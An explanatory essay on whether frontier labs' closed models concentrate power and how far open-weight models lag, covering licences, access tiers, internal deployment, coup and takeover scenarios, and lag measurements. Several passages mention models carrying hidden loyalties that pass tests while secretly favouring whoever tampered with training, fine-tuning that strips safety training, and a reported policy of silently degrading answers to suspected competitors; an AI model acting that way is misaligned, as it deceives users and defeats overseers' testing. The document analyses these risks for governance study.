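# Power concentration among frontier AI labs and the catching up of open-weight models

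## Open weights, closed models and the dispute over who holds power

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs decide, increasingly together with governments, who may use their newest models and on what terms. Other developers, most of them in China, publish models that anyone can download and run. These open-weight models are about four months behind on average, according to the Epoch AI estimate in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

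People disagree about whether closed models concentrate power and whether open weights spread it again. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a tension between sharing power through openness and limiting harm by keeping models closed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some models might make acute misuse possible if their developers published them, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers did not.

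### What a download contains

A model of this kind consists of a large set of numbers, the weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model reproduces the patterns in its training data. Training costs much more than running the finished model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives figures for a mid-sized example, the larger of its two models, which has 117 billion weights in a file of about 65 gigabytes. Training it took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, or some 240 years on a single chip, but one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can run it. Anyone who receives the file gets the result of that training without paying for it.

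Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so confidential data stays in house and no supplier meters the use. They can also change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples, which can take only hours on one good processor. *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history by the software consultancy Scott Logic, describes how the American search company Perplexity fine-tuned the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to reduce its censorship after it refused to discuss the events at Tiananmen Square. The same method can remove a model's safety training.

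Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also keep using the model. In June 2026 Anthropic retired two models from its API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model on the provider's machines. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that every application that relied on them had to migrate or break, while organisations running downloaded models faced no such deadline. The drawback is that nobody can recall weights after release, including from people who mean harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

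A download usually leaves out the training data and training code, so the user cannot check what went into the model or rebuild it. The user also needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the largest open-weight model to date. It has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty 80-gigabyte processors. Most companies that want to host such a model have to rent chips from a cloud provider, as Gordon (2026) noted in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. They can also buy access from a company that hosts it, and seven were offering K3 on the day the weights came out.

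*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes "release" from "access", which people tend to confuse. Release is a developer's decision to make a component available, while access depends on whether people have the resources and skills to use it.

### Open-weight is not open-source

Most downloadable models do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, although many people call them all "open source". The organization also publishes the usual definition of open-source software. Under its AI definition, users must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. For that they need the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release data that they cannot lawfully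 share. This exception remains contested. Some critics regard training data as the true source code of a model, while others point to privacy, consent and copyright.

The best-known releases fail to meet even this softened standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data information the definition requires. Some models do meet a strict standard, including the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI and a Swiss model for which a public consortium published weights, data and training code, but they get less attention and use than the big corporate releases.

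Licences can restrict how people use models they have downloaded. Under K3's licence, a business that sells model access as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Meta's Llama 2 licence had a similar clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Both clauses conflict with the freedom to use a system without asking permission. It is unclear how much such terms restrain users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Licences probably restrain large companies with assets to lose much more effectively than they restrain anonymous users.

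The choice of words affects policy. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, relay scholars' warnings about "open-washing", in which a company markets a system as open to impress regulators and customers but withholds what they need to scrutinise it. Moonshot, to its credit, calls K3 "open weight".

### Degrees of access

Several arrangements fall between a secret model and a fully published one. Solaiman distinguished six levels of access, but five are enough to show who can refuse a user, watch what the user does and cut the user off.

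| Degree of access | Example | Who can refuse | Who can monitor | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | DeepMind's Gopher at its announcement | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Selected partners | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | Developer, or a government through it | Developer | Developer, or a government through it |
| Public API | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | Developer, or a government through it | Developer | Developer, or a government through it |
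| Downloadable weights | Kimi K3, gpt-oss | Developer by licence only; hosts for their own customers | Hosts for their own customers; otherwise nobody | Hosts for their own customers; otherwise nobody |
| Full open source | OLMo | Hosts for their own customers; otherwise nobody | Hosts for their own customers; otherwise nobody | Hosts for their own customers; otherwise nobody |

Outsiders may not even know that the most closed models exist. A lab can still use such a model for its own research and products, which is called internal deployment.

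A developer may restrict one model to selected partners while offering almost the same model to everyone through an API. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic supplies it mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. Researchers use the term "structured access" when a developer offers capabilities through an interface that lets it enforce its policies, monitor users and revoke their access. In most such schemes the developer sets the conditions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators set them instead, which would give regulators the power to refuse access. Governments already intervene occasionally. In June 2026, US export controls temporarily restricted the Mythos and Fable models then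 available.

Developers give up the most control when they go from offering a model through an API to letting people download its weights. OpenAI acknowledges in its gpt-oss model card that attackers could retrain the published weights and that it would then have no way to add protections or "revoke access". A developer still controls its next model, however. Meta, for years the most prominent publisher of open weights, released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Users of the older Llama models could keep using them but had no claim on the successor. Full open source reduces that dependence somewhat, since outsiders who have the training recipe could train a successor themselves if they could pay for the computing power.

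### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The argument over release goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, and declined to publish the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared the model would be used to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, though it conceded that other researchers could reproduce its results. It released larger versions in stages and the full model after nine months, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to researchers whom it approved case by case. On March 3 someone posted a download link on 4chan and copies spread at once, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Within weeks hobbyists were running and fine-tuning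 LLaMA on laptops. A Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, concluded in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on May 4 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Most of Sernau's examples were cheap modifications of weights that Meta had paid to train, so they were good evidence of what it costs to adapt a strong model but not of what it costs to make one.

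DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, made a stronger case in January 2025 with R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning benchmarks at roughly a thirtieth of the API price, by Scott Logic's account. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day. The widely reported training cost of $5 million covered only a single run. On August 5, 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 according to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Goldman (2025) observed in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company kept its most valuable intellectual property to itself. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released the weights on July 27. It described the model as competitive with Fable 5, then the most advanced model in wide release, and Gordon reported that analysts had not expected this from China until early 2027. More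 than 50 organisations signed an open letter protesting against talk in Washington of banning Chinese open-weight models. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld the weights of their November 2026 flagships, while Amazon has released its first open-weight model, as UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports.

### Power, extreme concentration and capture

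Participants in this debate use "power" to mean anything from a good market position to world domination. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs (2026) draw on the sociologist Max Weber and define it as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. A lab that can make a customer comply by threatening to cut off access to a model has some power in this sense, as does a government that can order the lab to cut off access.

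Stead and Hobbs set a far higher bar for *extreme* concentration, which must meet three conditions at once. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire great power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. That actor or group must severely disempower a majority of people. The result must also be entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with a large market share and a lead of a few months falls well short of this. Stead and Hobbs classify scenarios but do not estimate how likely any of them is.

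They describe unequal access to the best models and to hardware as two of the routes to concentrated power. By their figures, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. They also consider a case in which a developer makes its systems widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit. Publishing weights can narrow the gap in access to models, but it doesn't change who owns the chips or determine who earns the money.

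Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. In the AI debate, those who allege it usually argue that safety rules such as licensing or compulsory testing would burden small firms and open-weight developers more than the frontier labs, and so shield the labs from competition.

Many of the loudest voices have a stake in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. Nvidia sells processors to developers of open and closed models alike, Meta has published weights and withheld them as its strategy changed, and the US government wants American companies to stay ahead while it restricts some of what they may release. Their statements are evidence of what they want, and need checking against other evidence on three questions:

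1. **Does control of access confer power?** A lab gains leverage from refusing service only if the people it refuses lose something important and have no good substitute.
2. **Are open-weight models closing the gap?** A steady lag of four months would mean that they keep pace without catching up, and any measurement against released models misses whatever the labs use only internally.
3. **Do safety rules entrench incumbents?** A rule can raise a rival's costs and also reduce a real danger, so it is not enough to show who profits from it.

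## Theory: why control over access may matter as much as control over use

Most public argument about dangerous AI concerns what people might do with it, such as writing malware or designing a pathogen. Rules on use address this problem by forbidding harmful acts by people who have the system, and developers can build some of these rules into a model by training it to refuse. Control over access determines who has the system at all, and which version they have.

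*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats misuse and concentration of power as separate categories of risk. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person with an AI tool. Concentration of power is a "systemic" risk that can arise from the way AI fits into an economy or a state, even if no individual system behaves badly. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who campaigns for an open research commons, complained that the safety debate had focused on misuse and barely examined who gets access. He also uses the essay to appeal for resources for that commons, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but the distinction does not depend on his argument.

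Suppose one company has a model far better than any other at spotting underpriced assets and planning election campaigns. The law forbids fraud, hacking and weapons work, and the authorities catch every offender. The company gives the full model to its own investment arm and to a political party it likes, sells a weaker version to the public, and turns some applicants away. None of this breaks a rule on use. Ten years later, the investment arm owns a large part of the economy and the party has not lost an election. Perfect enforcement of the rules on use did not prevent this, because the advantage came from having access to the full model when others did not.

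Lawmakers could respond with rules that bind the company itself. Competition law might stop it favouring its investment arm, and election law might treat the party's free service as a donation. But these are rules about access, since they tell the company whom it must serve and on what terms. To enforce them, an authority would have to know what the company has and who is using it. Even customers may not know what service they are getting. By Konwinski's account, Anthropic drew criticism in 2026 for a policy, since reversed, that could silently worsen its product's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system.

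### From unequal access to entrenched power

Unequal access leads to lasting power only if several things happen in turn. First, the gap must confer a real advantage. Stead and Hobbs describe gaps that open at three speeds. A lab or country may build a lead gradually, with each gain helping it make the next. A lead may also open rapidly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that everyone else falls behind. And control may change hands at once, when someone hacks a system, gives it a hidden allegiance, or seizes it by law or force. For example, a government that takes over a lab gains the lead without having built anything itself.

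The holder must then use the advantage against other people. A company that only sells better software does not meet this condition, because its customers are better off. Stead and Hobbs are concerned with rigging or bypassing political institutions, dictating terms to industries that cannot do without the company's systems, automating surveillance and coercion, and shaping what a population knows and believes. The economic route does not require a plot, because if governments and hospitals depend on one supplier's models, the supplier can resist regulation simply by being hard to replace.

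Heads of state normally depend on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who can desert them, and company bosses depend on boards and executives. A court ruling against a government takes effect because officials carry it out. Voters and workers have leverage because the state needs their taxes, their labour and their willingness to serve. If AI systems take over administration, policing and fighting, a leader needs the consent of fewer people, and a refusal does the leader less harm. The systems only have to be good enough to do the work of those who would have refused, even if they are no wiser than those people. That is much easier in a records office than in an army.

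An AI system could in principle refuse an unlawful order, as a conscientious official might, but whoever controls its training can remove that refusal. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that frontier labs often run in-house "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. They do this for ordinary research reasons, but it means that an obedient version already exists.

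Finally, the position has to become hard to reverse. Dominant companies and ruling parties usually lose their place eventually, to a rival, a recession or the death of a founder. Stead and Hobbs list ways in which AI might prevent this. A self-reinforcing lead could make it impossible for outsiders to challenge the holder. Society could come to depend on systems that no longer have any alternative. Values trained into those systems could outlast the leaders who chose them.

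*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines the most abrupt form of power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. It names three risk factors. The first is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader, such as military systems that follow a president's orders whether or not they are lawful. The second is hidden loyalty, where a model passes its tests and serves ordinary users while secretly favouring whoever tampered with its training. If labs use such a model to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI systems for strategy, cyberattack or weapons design that nobody else can match.

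Open weights affect these factors differently. They directly reduce exclusive access. They may help expose hidden loyalties, because outsiders can probe a downloaded model at length. Without the training data, though, outsiders may still miss a well-hidden loyalty. Open weights offer no protection against AI that is openly loyal to one leader, and could do harm, since a ruler without a frontier lab can download a strong model and fine-tune it to obey.

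Theory of this kind can show that a route exists and what has to be true for someone to take it, but not how likely the route is. If four steps each had an even chance, given the ones before, the chance of completing all four would be about 6%. At 90% each, it would be about 66%. Nobody has data that would settle which figure is closer to the truth. The history of coups is of limited help, because past plotters needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the argument rests on the assumption that future plotters won't need them.

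### What a lab can do before anyone else has the model

Both plotters and honest executives gain most from an AI system when outsiders do not know about it. Labs routinely have this advantage because they use unreleased models internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research expects that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that make them.

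OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Suppose a lab did the same today, and open-weight developers matched the model four months after its release. The lab would have had ten months' use of the model before anyone could download an equivalent, but a lag measured from release dates would include only four of those months. GPT-4 is a single old case, and competition pushes labs to release sooner, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. A lab will forgo that revenue only if the model is more valuable when kept for internal use.

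Control over access may matter as much as control over use because insiders get more out of the same model. Customers send requests through an interface that filters and logs them, while an employee may have a version with fewer safeguards and permission to read the company's code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for work that materially shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating models and doing AI research. It also warns that insiders could misuse such systems with no outside oversight.

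AI research is the most important use of a model that rivals lack, because it can widen the lead that made exclusive use possible. If the model doubled the speed of a lab's research, the lab would make a year's progress at its old pace in six months, while rivals would advance by only six months. The lab could then use the better model it had built to speed up its research again. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because choices that outsiders don't see determine which public systems will exist, and when.

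The size of the effect is uncertain. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. They also cite Sam Altman's targets for OpenAI of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Both men run companies that benefit from the impression of rapid progress. The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure research speed, because writing code faster helps only a little if researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish on scarce processors.

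When a model is released publicly, outsiders can learn about it from user reports, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny, but they learn about internal use only what the company chooses to disclose. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR criticises safety policies built around tests before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but they come too late for a model that the lab has already been using internally.

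Existing and proposed laws only partly cover AI systems that companies use internally. Kwon and Casper compared four frameworks as they stood in January 2026. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exemption for those built solely for scientific research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and neither provides for independent verification. A proposed US federal law would let officials demand code and weights, but its enforcement provisions would apply only once a company releases a system externally. Officials would also have to know already which company to ask. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because officials would need information to start oversight but could compel it only once oversight had started.

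### Equal weights, unequal chips

A company with enough processors to run 100,000 copies of an open-weight model has a thousand times the capacity of a university that can run 100, even though the copies are identical. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their computing power and data.

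He saw some merit in that. He thought computing power was fairly widely distributed, and that people could buy it and governments could control it to some extent. Influence over advanced AI would therefore follow existing wealth and political power, rather than simply going to whichever lab had a lucky breakthrough. He also thought a single company was more likely to make a decisive discovery alone than to gain a comparable advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. That premise is less plausible now, at least for groups of companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold so much AI computing capacity that open weights could shift power from a few labs to a few cloud providers, which themselves run or invest in some of those labs.

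Bostrom also described a case where openness would help a very small group. Suppose an advance needs three separate discoveries, and a large lab is ten times as likely as a small one to make each. If both work in secret, the large lab is roughly a thousand times as likely to make all three. If two of the discoveries are public, it is only ten times as likely to complete the set. A handful of people could then make the advance first, provided enough hardware is already available and only the final idea is missing.

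The objection about chips holds for anything that needs scale, including AI research and the surveillance of a whole population. It is weaker where quality matters more than quantity. A newspaper investigating a ministry, or a court testing an expert's claim, may need only a few copies of a good AI analyst. If anyone may host the weights, they can go to another host when one refuses them. Access to weights therefore helps people who want to check power more than people who want to match it.

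### The case for deliberate concentration

Bostrom's main worry about openness was that close races leave no time for caution. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build, and engineers can begin only once the rest of the system works, a developer with a year's lead can build it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a less careful rival. If safety makes a system run a hundred times slower, the safe version is no use to a company whose rival will sell the fast one. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safety measures.

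He weighed this against the lower chance that a small group would monopolise the benefits. He judged that, for someone mainly concerned with risks to humanity's survival, the political effects of openness looked negative on balance, though he called his conclusions tentative. He favoured openness about safety methods and project goals, and expected nearly any kind of openness to do good in the near term.

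His analysis concerned a regime in which developers publish code and ideas continuously. Releasing the weights of models some months behind the frontier is a milder step. A leader four months ahead of its nearest pursuer can pause for four months without falling behind, but pausing six months for safety work would put it two months behind. If another closed lab is only weeks behind, the leader can pause for only those weeks before that lab catches up, and withholding open-weight models would not give it more time.

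Some writers therefore propose merging the competitors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership, and ranks it against private projects and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership ranks first on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse by whoever runs it. It ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. A national project ranks worst on resistance to misuse, below private companies, because a government could turn it against its own democracy. These rankings are one scholar's judgements, not measurements, but they show that the case for concentration depends heavily on who would be in charge.

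The philosopher William MacAskill develops the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. A coalition of democracies would hold a monopoly on developing it, at least for a short time, so that they could slow down when necessary. Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into the model or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders MacAskill names, the United States would need the agreement of at least five of the other eight.

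MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them, if engineers can make such a scheme work. But running a model requires usable weights, so once the founders unlock them, somebody's data centre holds a working copy unless the chips themselves keep it hidden. MacAskill is tentative about the whole plan, and concentration of power is one of his main hesitations. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) likewise includes "internal power grabs" among the emergencies for which such a project should prepare.

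In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess, held with great uncertainty, is that merging Western AGI projects into one would do more harm than good. They accept that a merger would reduce racing between Western labs, but it might not reduce racing with China, which could respond by centralising its own effort and trying harder to steal weights. A single project would also have no competitor to expose its malpractice and little commercial reason to sell its best systems. Its designers could require it to sell access and submit to audits, but it could abandon those policies more easily than a company could abandon a practice its survival depends on. Hadshar and Davidson say they have seen no plan that comes close to adequately explaining what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

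In a later proposal, *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, Bostrom seeks a middle ground between these positions. Companies would keep developing AGI within a framework set by government, while investors worldwide bought shares in them. This would spread the profits and seems more achievable than a treaty. It would do less to widen access, because a shareholder with a tiny stake receives dividends but has no practical say over which customers the company serves or what it runs internally.

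### Rival labs as a check

Several frontier labs now compete, and Hadshar and Davidson give good reasons to value this. Rivals have the expertise to find faults in one another's systems and a motive to publicise them. They also have to sell strong models at reasonable prices, because a customer refused by one lab can go to another. On this view, people outside the labs already have considerable power, and open weights only add another supplier to a market that already works.

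That protection covers the models labs sell. Competitors can test a model for bias or hidden loyalties only if it is public. Labs also have less incentive to sell access to a model once they earn more by using it to speed up their own research than by serving customers. And the labs are not fully independent of one another if they answer to the same government. Hadshar and Davidson observe that there is only one US president, and expect the US government to have close ties with the labs, however many there are. If an order bound all American labs at once, their customers could not switch to another American lab, but they could keep using open weights they had already downloaded.

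Much also depends on how fast a lead can grow. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. It also allows that competitors may soon catch up and that not much may happen. Competition will probably keep limiting any one lab's power if rivals and open-weight developers stay within a few months of the leader and those months bring only modest gains. But if a few months of exclusive use can produce a decisive lead, competition will fail when people need it most. How much capability a lag of a few months represents therefore needs to be measured.

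### More holders, more attackers

Wide access also equips people who want to do damage. Bostrom gives the example of a technology that makes it cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism while protection against it stays prohibitively expensive. Once many independent actors have that technology, someone will eventually release the organism, by accident or on purpose. The risk grows quickly with the number of holders. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with a thousand.

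This is a serious argument against publishing everything, but it holds only if attack is easier than defence in the field concerned and the model gives attackers something they could not get from existing tools. Both are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between biology and computer security. Where defenders benefit as much as attackers, spreading access could even lower the risk.

The arithmetic also suggests that checking power and preventing attacks call for different numbers of holders. A monopoly ends when a few independent institutions have comparable systems, even if the public cannot download them. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends something similar, that developers share powerful capabilities among several stakeholders so that no small group has exclusive access. A legislature, an audit office and a handful of universities could hold the strongest models under conditions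 that would be unworkable for the general public. But somebody would have to choose those institutions and could later remove them, so whoever had that power would still control access.

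## How many months open-weight models are behind

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, researchers choose a scale for comparing models and a rule for when two scores count as equal, and either choice can double the estimate. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from about two months to about ten.

All of these figures measure how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now. The time open-weight developers will need to match today's best closed model may differ, and nobody can know it until they have done so.

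### Epoch AI's procedure

The most widely quoted figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions and tasks) into one number. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so Epoch uses a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

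For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI went through every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 and did the following:

1. It picked the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those released by that day.
2. It compared that model with each of the models that had held the overall record in the past.
3. It found the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
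4. It counted the days since that date.

The average of these daily counts is the lag.

The third step needs a statistical test because benchmark scores are noisy. Epoch AI used the bootstrap, a method in which it drew scores at random from its full set of benchmark results, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. It recalculated every model's ECI from this resampled set and repeated the process many times. If the open-weight model beat the old record holder in at least 5% of the resampled sets, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up. Both scores in each comparison come from the same resampled set, so a draw that raises every model's score is not mistaken for a difference between the two.

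The average lag under the 5% rule is four months. The rule is generous, since an open-weight model could lose 94% of the comparisons and still count as level. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best single estimate (its point estimate) to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. Six months is the better guess at how long open-weight models take to draw level, while four months is how long the closed leaders have been ahead by a margin too large to attribute to noise.

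The average gap in scores was 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. This is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This also suggests that four months is on the low side.

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, with an ECI of 151.6. The first closed model in Epoch AI's table to score above that was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, with a score of 153.5. The previous closed record was 150.2, set by GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. On point estimates, K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or five months, behind.

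Under the 5% rule, the lag could be much lower. The uncertainty ranges for K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) overlap. If K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in enough of the reshuffled sets, the count starts from the next record, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models set on December 11, 2025, and the lag falls to 130 days. If K2.6 also beats those models often enough, the count starts on February 5, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and the lag falls to 74 days.

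Point estimates have the opposite problem, because a tiny difference in score can change the measured lag by weeks. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 0.09 points more than OpenAI's o3-pro. That puts it 173 days behind GPT-5, the first closed model with a higher score. If it had scored a tenth of a point less, it would have been 231 days behind o3-pro.

### The lag grows between releases

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag more simply, as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open-weight model's score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores came from the Progress Index, which is produced by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis and puts models from different years on a common scale.

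Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, 29 days later, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, which shortens it.

Figures taken on the day an open-weight model is released show the lag at its lowest. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on July 27, 2026. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it before K3.1 Pro arrived 100 days later, the lag would have grown to 195 days and averaged about 145 days, or nearly five months, over that period. Epoch AI's day-by-day average accounts for this growth, so it is a better guide to the lag that users of open-weight models experience.

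Release-day headlines can mislead in the same way. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Moonshot announced K3, reported that K3 had placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a text ranking by the evaluation site Arena. It also reported that US officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Moonshot described K3 as competitive with Fable 5, which would imply a lag of 48 days when the weights came out. But by Raschka's figure of 95 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on April 23, the American lead had shrunk to about three months.

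### Longer lags for some users

Lags are shortest for people willing to use Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December 2026, scored 323 on the index that Raschka used. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on December 1. On December 3, Ergo was 177 days behind, while K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind. An organisation that cannot use Chinese models, because of its own policy or its government's, therefore faces nearly twice the lag, a difference of about three months.

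The lag also depends on hardware, and most comparisons test open-weight models on large clusters that somebody else owns. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* says that the serving configuration Mozilla lists for Kimi K3 needs 64 or more processors. The best open-weight model of any size was only 3 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at the time, but the best that fits on one server was 10 points below, and the best that fits on one processor was 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor matched frontier performance within a year. So someone running a model at home may be up to a year behind, while a company that rents a cluster is only a few months behind.

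### One model, four lags

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, and three evaluators judged how far behind closed models it was. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looked for the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested hacking skills in two ways. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran benchmarks in several fields.

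| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 6.8 months |
| Benchmark suite (CAISI) | Best US models of the time | About 8 months |

The US government has a stake in the result, so CAISI's figure needs to be checked against another source. The British government's tests cover only one field, but the longer of the two suggests a similar lag. CAISI's other evaluations of Chinese models are consistent with this. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. In 2026, it judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the strongest hacking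 skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still well below the strongest closed American models.

Open-weight models seem to fall further behind closed ones when they have to work alone for a long time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes two AISI tests, one made up of short tasks such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, and the other a simulated 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and about seven on the network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the test used fewer scenarios and AISI could not tell whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The reason for the failure may not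 matter much to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

The lag is similar on other specialised tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 6 to 7 months on a cybersecurity-only version of its index. A month earlier, it had reported a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. That test uses only 60 photographs of three builds, so it would be weak evidence alone, but it measures a skill unrelated to cybersecurity.

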